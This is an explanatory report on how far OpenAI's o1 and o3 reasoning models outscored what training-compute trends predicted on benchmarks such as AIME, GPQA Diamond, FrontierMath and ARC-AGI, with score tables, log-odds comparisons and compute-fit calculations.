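# Benchmark and capability-index jumps after OpenAI's o1 and o3, measured against training-compute trends

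## Reasoning models, training compute and benchmark scores

Reasoning models are large language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, followed by o1 in December and o3 in April 2025. They scored far higher than OpenAI's earlier models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Earlier gains of that size had usually come with large increases in training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, but o1 seems to have used little more than its predecessor. Researchers have since tried to determine how far the new models departed from the earlier relation between compute and scores, and whether AI progress in general has been faster since their release.

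### The models and their dates

Most comparisons start from GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2024, a non-reasoning model that accepts text, audio, images and video. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that it matched the older GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price.

o1-preview was an early version of o1, which OpenAI was still preparing for release. o1-mini was a smaller model. OpenAI (2024) slanted its pretraining towards science and mathematics and then put it through the same reinforcement learning as o1, which left it close to o1 at competition problems but weak on general facts. o3-mini succeeded o1-mini, and o3 succeeded o1. (OpenAI skipped "o2" to avoid a clash with the telephone company of that name, VentureBeat reported.)

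- 13 May 2024: GPT-4o.
- 12 September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI published scores for the unreleased o1 on the same day.
- 5 December 2024: o1, at first for ChatGPT subscribers, as VentureBeat (2024) reported.
- 20 December 2024: preview of o3 and o3-mini, which Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, covered that day. Only selected outside researchers were to get access, for safety testing.
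- 31 January 2025: o3-mini.
- 16 April 2025: o3, together with a smaller model, o4-mini.

The o3 preview of December 2024 and the o3 released in April 2025 are different models. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested both, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI reported to it. The released o3 reads images as well as text, has less computation available per question, and was tuned further for chat and other products. The preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI did not train the released model directly on that benchmark. A December score is therefore poor evidence of what the April model could do, and a chart that labels both models "o3" is misleading.

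The early reasoning models are becoming hard to test again. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API and deprecated o1, according to a note added to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced them.

### How a reasoning model comes about

A language model contains billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training begins with pretraining, in which a program runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) more accurately. For o1, that text included web pages, scientific literature, paywalled archives and datasets that OpenAI built itself, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2024). Pretraining was by far the largest stage of training for the early reasoning models, as it had been for non-reasoning models.

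Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards outputs that a grader scores well. OpenAI has not published its algorithm, but usually the model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time. A grader, often a short program, checks the final answers. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely, and repeats the process with other problems. GPT-4o also had further training after pretraining, but o1 is a reasoning model because its reinforcement learning worked on long chains of thought.

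Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* treats o1 as a specialised extension of telling a model to "think step by step", a prompting trick that researchers described in 2022. Such a prompt draws only on reasoning the model learned in earlier training, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. According to OpenAI, this training made o1 better at correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and dropping approaches that were not working.

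The recipe depends on answers that a grader can check, which favours mathematics and programming over, say, fiction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thinks this is probably part of why reasoning models improved a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question. A model produces its output token by token, and each token requires computation, so a chain of thought ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much. Researchers call the computation used to produce an answer test-time compute. OpenAI's launch post for o1 plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute.

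Users can often choose how much compute a reasoning model uses to answer. With o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) offered developers low, medium and high "reasoning effort". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives results for two configurations of the o3 preview, one of which used 172 times as much compute as the other. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with its "extended thinking" switched on as without it. A reasoning model therefore has a separate benchmark score for each level of effort, and its training compute does not include the extra compute it uses when answering.

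### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines the quantity as the number of FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. For language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

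training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the product of 2 and 3. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass through the model to work out how each parameter should change. That pass takes about twice as much computation as prediction, so the total is three times that of prediction alone. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use this method, and so does *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The GPT-3 calculation leaves out the attention operation because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

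OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about 120 times GPT-3's training compute.

Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* (2026) calls the formula the standard approximation and, for these models, counts only the active parameters.

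The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text. By the same reasoning as above, generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about 6 more. The total depends on how many attempts the developer generated, how long they were and how many it used for training, and developers seldom publish these figures. In a later essay on software progress, Epoch AI finds too little public data on compute after pretraining to establish a growth trend. OpenAI has not published parameter and token counts for GPT-4o or o1, so training-compute figures for these models are outsiders' estimates.

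### Why scores were expected to follow compute

Within a family of models, more pretraining compute has reliably brought better scores. Epoch AI calls this relation "empirically robust", and its guide to estimating compute cites scaling studies by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Those studies found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as compute grows. Models that predict text better also tend to answer exam questions better, although this link is weaker than the one between compute and prediction errors.

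The restriction to one family matters because models of the same family share much of their data and methods, so compute is the main thing that differs between them. Across families and years, better data and algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The essay's rough conclusion is that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times over each year, with very wide uncertainty. This trend can explain why a new model beats a curve fitted to old ones, but it less easily explains a large shift between two models released a few months apart.

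The curve also has a particular shape. A percentage score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, and on a multiple-choice test the practical floor is the score from guessing. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, scores therefore tend to trace an S-curve, or sigmoid: nearly flat while a benchmark is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again as the model runs out of questions to get wrong. In its simplest form, with a floor of zero, the curve is

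score = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which the model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. Take an invented benchmark with k = 2. Each tenfold increase in compute then moves the score along the sequence 2, 12, 50, 88, 98. The same increase is worth 10 points at either end and 38 in the middle. A gain in percentage points thus reveals little about the underlying improvement until one knows where on the curve it happened.

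### A jump without the compute

Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning models it examined most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. It compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 and o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the invented curve above, 20% more compute adds at most about 4 points. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o answered 51% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 answered 77%. For 20% more compute to produce that difference, the curve would have to be between seven and eight times as steep, and doubling compute would then raise a model's score from 10% to 91%. Benchmark scores rose much more gradually than that before o1.

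The 20% figure is a judgement in a footnote, with no calculation attached, and it is easier to accept for o1 than for o3. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it said it had increased the training compute for reinforcement learning by "an additional order of magnitude", apparently relative to o1. If both models were built on GPT-4o and o3 still stayed under the 20% limit, o1's reinforcement learning must have used less than about 2% of GPT-4o's training compute. That is possible, though OpenAI described the pipeline behind o1 as "high-compute". Epoch AI also regards its pairing of o3 with GPT-4o as speculative, since o3 may well have been built on the later GPT-4.1. The puzzle would remain even if the 20% figure were far too low, because the invented curve would give o1 at most 15 extra points for twice the compute of GPT-4o.

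Longer thinking accounts for part of the gap, since o1 uses more computation on each answer. Extra computation at the time of use did much less for GPT-4o. When OpenAI drew 64 answers from GPT-4o to each GPQA Diamond question and took the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose only from 51% to 56%. Another way of using the computation might have helped more, but the result suggests that o1 learned in training to benefit from long chains of thought, which GPT-4o could not do.

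### Size, speed and cause

Researchers measure the size of the jump by comparing models from about the same time. They estimate how far the reasoning models scored above the trend, either in points or in the extra compute an older kind of model would have needed to match them.

A level jump is a one-off rise in a trend line, which then climbs at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. It takes years of later models to establish whether progress also became faster after a jump. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on a capability index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A level jump of 8 points would put them 18 points up after one year and 28 after two. A slope change to 15 points a year would put them 15 points up after one year and 30 after two. The two lines cross after about 19 months, and with noisy scores and a handful of models, they are hard to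 tell apart for some time before and after that. Both changes can also happen together. OpenAI reported that scores kept improving as it scaled up reinforcement learning for o3, which suggests that o1 had not used up the gains from the method and is one reason to take a slope change seriously.

The timing of the benchmark and capability-index jumps is weak evidence that reasoning training caused them, because developers were also improving their data and pretraining methods over the same months. The best test would compare two models that share the same pretraining and differ only in reasoning training. Epoch AI had to guess which models form such pairs. It calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and for its Claude comparison it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added.

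## Scores in mathematics, science and coding when o1 and o3 appeared

OpenAI's launch post for o1 compared it with GPT-4o, then four months old. With one attempt per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Three months later, OpenAI's charts for the o3 preview showed o3 solving 97%. Gains on other tests of mathematics, science and programming were also large, but their size depends on how many attempts a model had, how much computation it used and which version the testers ran.

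### The seven tests

- AIME 2024: 30 competition problems from two exams, each with a whole-number answer between 0 and 999.
- MATH: problems from American mathematics contests, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 hardest test questions.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts the accuracy of experts with PhDs at 65%, and that of skilled non-experts with web access at 34%.
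- Codeforces: programming contests in which the model's code must pass hidden tests. The result is a rating on the Elo scale, as in chess.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 tasks, each of which gives the model a real software project and a description of a fault to repair.
- FrontierMath: several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. A typical one takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days.
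- ARC-AGI-1: puzzles on coloured grids. The model sees a few examples of an input and its output, works out the rule and applies it to a new input.

### From GPT-4o to o3

Most of the September 2024 scores below come from OpenAI's launch post. The SWE-bench scores for o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI (2024), the announcement that opened o1 to developers on 17 December. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, copied the charts from the o3 preview as OpenAI showed them, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported o3's results on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. For the released o3, OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified come from the technology site Beebom, the Codeforces rating from the newsletter The Pulse, and the AIME score from *o3*, an entry on the aggregator site AI Stats. ARC Prize and Epoch AI ran their own tests.

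| Test | Setting | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 preview (Dec 2024) | o3 as released (Apr 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | – | 92%* |
| AIME 2024 | vote over 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7%* | – |
| MATH, all levels | one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | – | 83.3%* |
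| GPQA Diamond | vote over 64 attempts | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 87.7%* | – |
| Codeforces rating | up to 10 submissions | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,727* | 2,706* |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's runs | – | 41.3% | 48.9% | 71.7%* | 69.1%* |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, high compute | about 2% (best earlier model) | – | – | 25.2% | – |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI's run | – | – | – | – | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | lower compute | 5% | 13% | 25% | 75.7% | 41% |
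| ARC-AGI-1 | higher compute | – | – | 32% | 87.5% | 53% |

An asterisk marks a score whose number of attempts is unclear. OpenAI ran the released o3 at high reasoning effort. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used the 477 tasks that worked on its systems.

The o3 preview's AIME and GPQA scores are in the voting rows because OpenAI's December charts compare them with the September voting results for o1-preview and o1. Subtracting o1's single-attempt AIME score from o3's 96.7% gives a gain of 22 points, but the December chart shows a gain of 13. There is a smaller inconsistency in OpenAI's September post, where GPT-4o's AIME score is 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table.

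The name "o1" also covers more than one model. The version that OpenAI gave developers in December scored 79.2% on AIME, 96.4% on MATH and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, which was higher than the September version in mathematics and slightly lower in science. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret on tests this small. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and if the GPQA questions were a random sample of all such questions, each GPQA score would have a standard error of about 3 points. On GPQA, o1's four-point lead over o1-preview is therefore weak evidence of progress, but its 27-point lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

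Gains differed by subject even within one test. From GPT-4o to o1, single-attempt accuracy on GPQA rose from 60% to 93% in physics, from 40% to 65% in chemistry, and only from 62% to 69% in biology. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score rose from 88.0% to 90.8%. The largest improvements came on problems that take several steps of calculation or deduction, and the tests in OpenAI's post were weighted towards such problems.

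Programming results depended heavily on the number of attempts. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school programmers. With the 50 submissions per problem that contestants had, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. It would have averaged 156 points if it had picked its submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Reported Codeforces ratings also vary. OpenAI rated o1 at 1,673 in September and 1,891 in its December chart. AI Stats lists the released o3 at 2,517, while The Pulse lists it at 2,706, perhaps because OpenAI let the model run code in one test and not in the other.

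Outside tests by Epoch AI support the general picture. The May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored about 49% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 50.6% OpenAI reported, and about 49% on MATH Level 5. o1 did far better on both tests. Reasoning models also far outperformed non-reasoning ones on *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, Epoch AI's substitute for AIME, which consists of 45 problems by students on an olympiad training programme.

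Most of the GPQA scores that developers published closely matched Epoch AI's own measurements. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% and Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to prompts and other settings. A gap of that size would considerably change the estimated gain from GPT-4o to o1 but would not eliminate it.

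### FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice-president for research, said that o3 could score over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark, when no earlier model had scored more than about 2%. OpenAI ran that test itself. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished.

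OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower figure for o3, drawing the result as a bar in two shades of blue. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a Second Thoughts blog post, interpreted the darker part as a low-compute result and the lighter part as a high-compute one. BusinessGhana reported that the lower figure matched Epoch AI's later result. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the weaker result, but the higher number that people repeated came from a setting that customers never received.

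Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and submit answers) or more test-time compute. It also tested o3 on 180 problems from November 2024, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from a later edition.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the released o3 probably did worse on the old problems too. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all the earlier ones and the released o3 solved the same 45, it would have scored 15.5% even if it failed every added problem. Epoch AI excluded ten problems it had published from the 290, but if all ten had been among the 45, the score would still have been 12%.

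That leaves the model, the scaffold and the compute. According to BusinessGhana, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimised the production model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ. ARC Prize said every compute setting of the released o3 was smaller than the one it had tested in December.

Epoch AI's own setup may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 it raised its limit on tokens per problem tenfold, to one million, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse lists o4-mini first in the April 2025 results, with 15% to 19%, o3-mini second and o3 third. It is odd that OpenAI's strongest model finished behind two smaller ones, and a tight token limit could explain it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the scaffold, the compute or the model, because OpenAI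 has not published enough detail about its December runs.

OpenAI's access to the problems caused a separate dispute. Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" after it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. OpenAI could therefore have tuned its methods on the benchmark. The drop from 25% to 10% does not show that it did, since the other differences could also cause a drop. Comparing one model's scores on the 50 withheld problems and on the rest would give much better evidence.

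Both scores also come from a flawed edition of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some answers marked wrong in 2024 and 2025 may have been right. The early results still show that o3 could solve problems that older models could not, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### ARC-AGI-1: 76% and 53%

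The December result on ARC-AGI-1 comes from ARC Prize rather than OpenAI. ARC Prize ran the preview itself on 100 puzzles that it keeps from the public, at two compute settings chosen by OpenAI. o3 scored 75.7% in the cheaper setting, with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% in the other, with 1,024 attempts. Dividing the token counts published by ARC Prize by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts of the same length. ARC Prize put the cost per puzzle at $26 in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the other, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people.

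The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort when ARC Prize tested it in April 2025. At medium effort it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as failures. It would have scored 60% if it had solved them all. At high effort it answered only 37 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard. ARC Prize also said that the answers that arrived first were more often correct, so a score based on those 37 would probably have been too high.

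At medium effort, the released model scored 16 to 23 points lower than even the preview's lower-compute setting. Less test-time compute, the extra tuning for chat and the preview's training on ARC puzzles may each explain some of the gap. According to ARC Prize's December post, those puzzles came from the public training set, which is separate from the 100 test puzzles, so the preview had been trained on the format but probably not on the test answers.

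Having fewer attempts probably explains only part of the difference. In December, 171 times as many attempts raised the score by just 12 points. But the first few attempts may help far more than the thousandth, so that figure is a poor guide to how a model scores with only one or two. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without the ARC training data, so no one knows how many points that training added.

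The released o3's 53% was still a large gain over GPT-4o's 5% and o1's maximum of 32%. ARC Prize reports that systems that write a single chain of thought typically score no higher than about 30%. But the released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format.

### Why percentage points mislead

Because the S-curve that relates scores to training compute flattens near the top, log-odds compare gains more fairly than percentage points do. The odds of a correct answer are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

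log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. Here are two single-attempt gains from OpenAI's September table:

| Gain | Scores | Percentage points | Odds | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o to o1 | 50.6% to 77.3% | 26.7 | 1.02 to 3.41 | 1.20 |
| MATH, o1-preview to o1 | 85.5% to 94.8% | 9.3 | 5.90 to 18.2 | 1.13 |

The GPQA gain is almost three times the MATH gain in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds because the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled on both benchmarks. On MATH, o1 made almost two-thirds fewer errors than o1-preview.

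On the simplest S-curve, with a floor of zero, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, where k is the steepness of the curve. Because k differs between benchmarks, equal gains in log-odds on two tests can correspond to different increases in compute. Estimating k requires data on earlier models. The GPQA gain of 1.20 would correspond to four times the compute if k were 2, and sixteen times if k were 1.

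The conversion to log-odds does not account for guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. If the scale runs from 25% to 100% instead of from zero, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 rises from 1.20 to 1.49. Log-odds also exaggerate the effect of luck near the ceiling. On the 30 AIME questions, going from 15 correct answers to 16 adds 0.13, while going from 28 to 29 adds 0.73. The o3 preview's 96.7% corresponds to 29 correct answers, so its log-odds depend heavily on a single question.

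Differences in Codeforces ratings already correspond to odds. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated contestant finishes ahead. The 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in September 2024 corresponds to odds of about 145 to 1. The 836-point gap between o1 and o3 in OpenAI's December chart corresponds to about 120 to 1, so by this measure the second step was almost as big as the first. These are odds of beating an opponent, so they are not comparable with the odds of answering a science question correctly.

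### What became of the tests

Most of these benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. OpenAI said in September 2024 that frontier models already did too well on MATH for it to be useful. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, has stopped running a 500-question version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads the last leaderboard in Vals AI's *MATH 500*, from January 2026, with 96.4%, the same score OpenAI had reported for o1 on MATH thirteen months earlier. The question sets and settings may differ, but a test whose top score hardly changes in a year is a poor measure of progress during that year.

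GPQA Diamond remained useful somewhat longer. The o3 preview scored 87.7%, leaving about 24 of the 198 questions unsolved. Vals AI has retired this test too, and its *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September 2026. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which leaves about seven questions unsolved, too few to tell strong models apart.

AIME scores were close to the maximum when o3 came out. OpenAI reported that the released o3, using a Python interpreter, scored 98.4% on the 2025 exams in one attempt, and that the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. It warned against comparing these results with scores from models without tools. In later documentation for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI reported a score of 95.2% for the released o3 on AIME 2024, also with tools.

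ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-1 as "now saturating" on the day it published the o3 preview's score. It cited o3's result and an ensemble of inexpensive programs from a public competition that could solve 81% of a private set of puzzles. Two harder editions followed. Fortune (2026) reports that ARC Prize measured a score of 99.9% on the newer one, ARC-AGI-3, for GPT-6 Astra in an especially powerful configuration.

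After raising the token limit, Epoch AI measured a score of 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, on the 290 private problems from FrontierMath's main tiers. Corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 ended that series of scores, and results on the new edition are not directly comparable with o3's.

### Release-day scores as evidence

The scores in developers' tables can change after publication. OpenAI revised two of o3's image-test scores on the day of release because it had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Fortune reported that in OpenAI's September 2026 post for GPT-6 Astra, a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said adjustments between draft and final versions were normal. Corrections of that size would not erase the large gains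 of 2024, but they could erase a five-point lead.

The choice of tests is a bigger problem, because developers show the benchmarks on which a new model does well, and o1's training suited problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI looked for this bias by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models across its whole collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10% of the tests and gained more than five points on most of the others. The improvement was broad, though Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark collections favour questions with clear answers.

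OpenAI's announcements contain some evidence that longer thinking does not explain all of the progress from one reasoning model to the next. The December version of o1 used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens per request than o1-preview, yet it scored 79% on AIME, compared with 42% for o1-preview. OpenAI also said that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time. But OpenAI did not say how many tokens each model used on the benchmarks, and its claims do not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, better data or a stronger pretrained model.

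François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, wrote of o3's result for ARC Prize, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The scores are consistent with his claim but don't establish it, because OpenAI's tables omit training compute and don't include a much larger non-reasoning model. Testing the claim requires a curve fitted to earlier models, and preferably a model such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a large increase in pretraining.

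## What compute fits predicted, and GPT-4.5 as a test

A compute fit predicts a model's benchmark score from its training compute. Researchers can use one to estimate what o1 would have scored if it had improved only as much as its extra training compute would normally allow. GPT-4.5 can help test the fit because OpenAI trained it with much more compute than GPT-4o but without reasoning training. If the earlier relation between compute and scores still held, GPT-4.5 should have scored close to the fit's prediction.

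### How a compute fit is made

Researchers record the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known, then adjust the steepness and midpoint of an S-curve until it passes as close as possible to those scores. To test the curve's predictions, they repeat the fit without the largest models and compare those models' real scores with the predicted ones.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide a small example. In Epoch AI's tests, the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 22%, 39% and 45% on MATH Level 5. Their training compute was about 7.2 × 10²³, 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the smallest took as much as the Llama 3 model of the same size. Here is a fit to the two smaller models, with the largest held out:

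- The scores of 22% and 39% correspond to log-odds of −1.27 and −0.45.
- The 70-billion model took 11 times the compute of the 8-billion model, or 1.04 on the base-10 logarithmic scale.
- The steepness k is therefore 0.82 / 1.04, or 0.79.
- The largest model lies another 0.68 along the scale, so its predicted log-odds are −0.45 + 0.79 × 0.68 = 0.09, which is a score of 52%.

The prediction was 7 points above the actual score of 45%. A serious fit needs more than two models, but a single family seldom has many. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that researchers often have only three to five.

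Pooling model families gives more data points. David Owen pooled publicly available models and fit their benchmark scores to compute. The drawback, as Ruan and colleagues point out, is that some families get much more out of the same compute than others. In a pooled fit, those differences count as noise.

An average over many tasks should be easier to predict than any one of them, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a fit missed each of 25 tasks by about 20 points and the errors were independent, it would miss their average by only about 4 points. AIME and GPQA Diamond are single tests, so a miss of several points on either is not unusual.

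### Predicting scores from shared skills

Ruan and colleagues found a way to pool model families without assuming that they all use compute equally well. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests, including MMLU, the school-mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few weighted combinations of scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a general-ability score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

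Their model has two steps, written here in terms of scores instead of errors:

log-odds of score ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

S is the set of skill values for a model. The first equation is the same for every family, with β and α fitted separately for each test. In the second, θ and ν differ from family to family, so one family can gain more skill than another from the same compute. The data supported this form, since general ability within each family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

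The first equation predicts a model's score on a harder test from its skills, as measured on standard tests. It doesn't use training compute as an input, so it can be applied even to a model such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed. Together, the two equations can also express a model's skill as the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it.

For the main hold-out test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model. They then predicted the scores of 30 larger models. The tests included four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the ability to do them seemed to appear suddenly in large models. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the smaller models could already do them. Skill values predicted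 the larger models' scores accurately. Training compute predicted them much less accurately and fitted even the smaller models' scores poorly.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models collected by 1 September, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. The predictions held up, but the check ended eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it provides no evidence about reasoning models.

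Another of their experiments suggests how well a fit could have predicted o1's performance. They fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and could predict both for large models from the results of small ones. The prompting helped more capable models more. A new method can therefore have a predictable curve of its own, but fitting that curve requires results from weaker models that use the method. Outsiders had no series of smaller o1-style models to fit before September 2024. In terms of the second equation, o1 came from a family with unusually favourable values of θ or ν, which cannot be estimated in advance from other families.

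### The prediction for o1

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an Epoch AI analysis (Denain, 2025), gives the most useful slopes for the tests o1 was best known for. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute went with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 more on MATH Level 5, though the MATH results were much more scattered. Near the middle of the simplest S-curve, these slopes correspond to k of about 0.5 and 0.7, far below the k = 2 of the invented benchmark used earlier to illustrate the curve.

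The predicted gain from extra compute is

points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for each model from o1-preview to the o3 preview added between 1% and 30% to the compute of its base model. It presumed that the base models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Even at 30%, the formula gives only 12 × log₁₀(1.3) = 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI's own test results show much larger gains:

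| Models | Test | Predicted gain | Scores | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | GPQA Diamond | 0.1 to 1.4 | 49% to 70% | 21 |
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | MATH Level 5 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 48% to 68% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini to o1-mini | GPQA Diamond | 0.1 to 1.4 | 40% to 61% | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini to o1-mini | MATH Level 5 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 48% to 81% | 33 |

The full o1 is missing because Epoch AI's table does not include it. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Even if OpenAI had doubled the training compute, the slopes would predict a gain of only 4 points on that benchmark and 5 on MATH Level 5.

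This report uses a score of 70% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, but another Epoch AI table lists 50%, which would mean almost no gain over GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 73%, so the 50% is probably an error or the result of a different setup.

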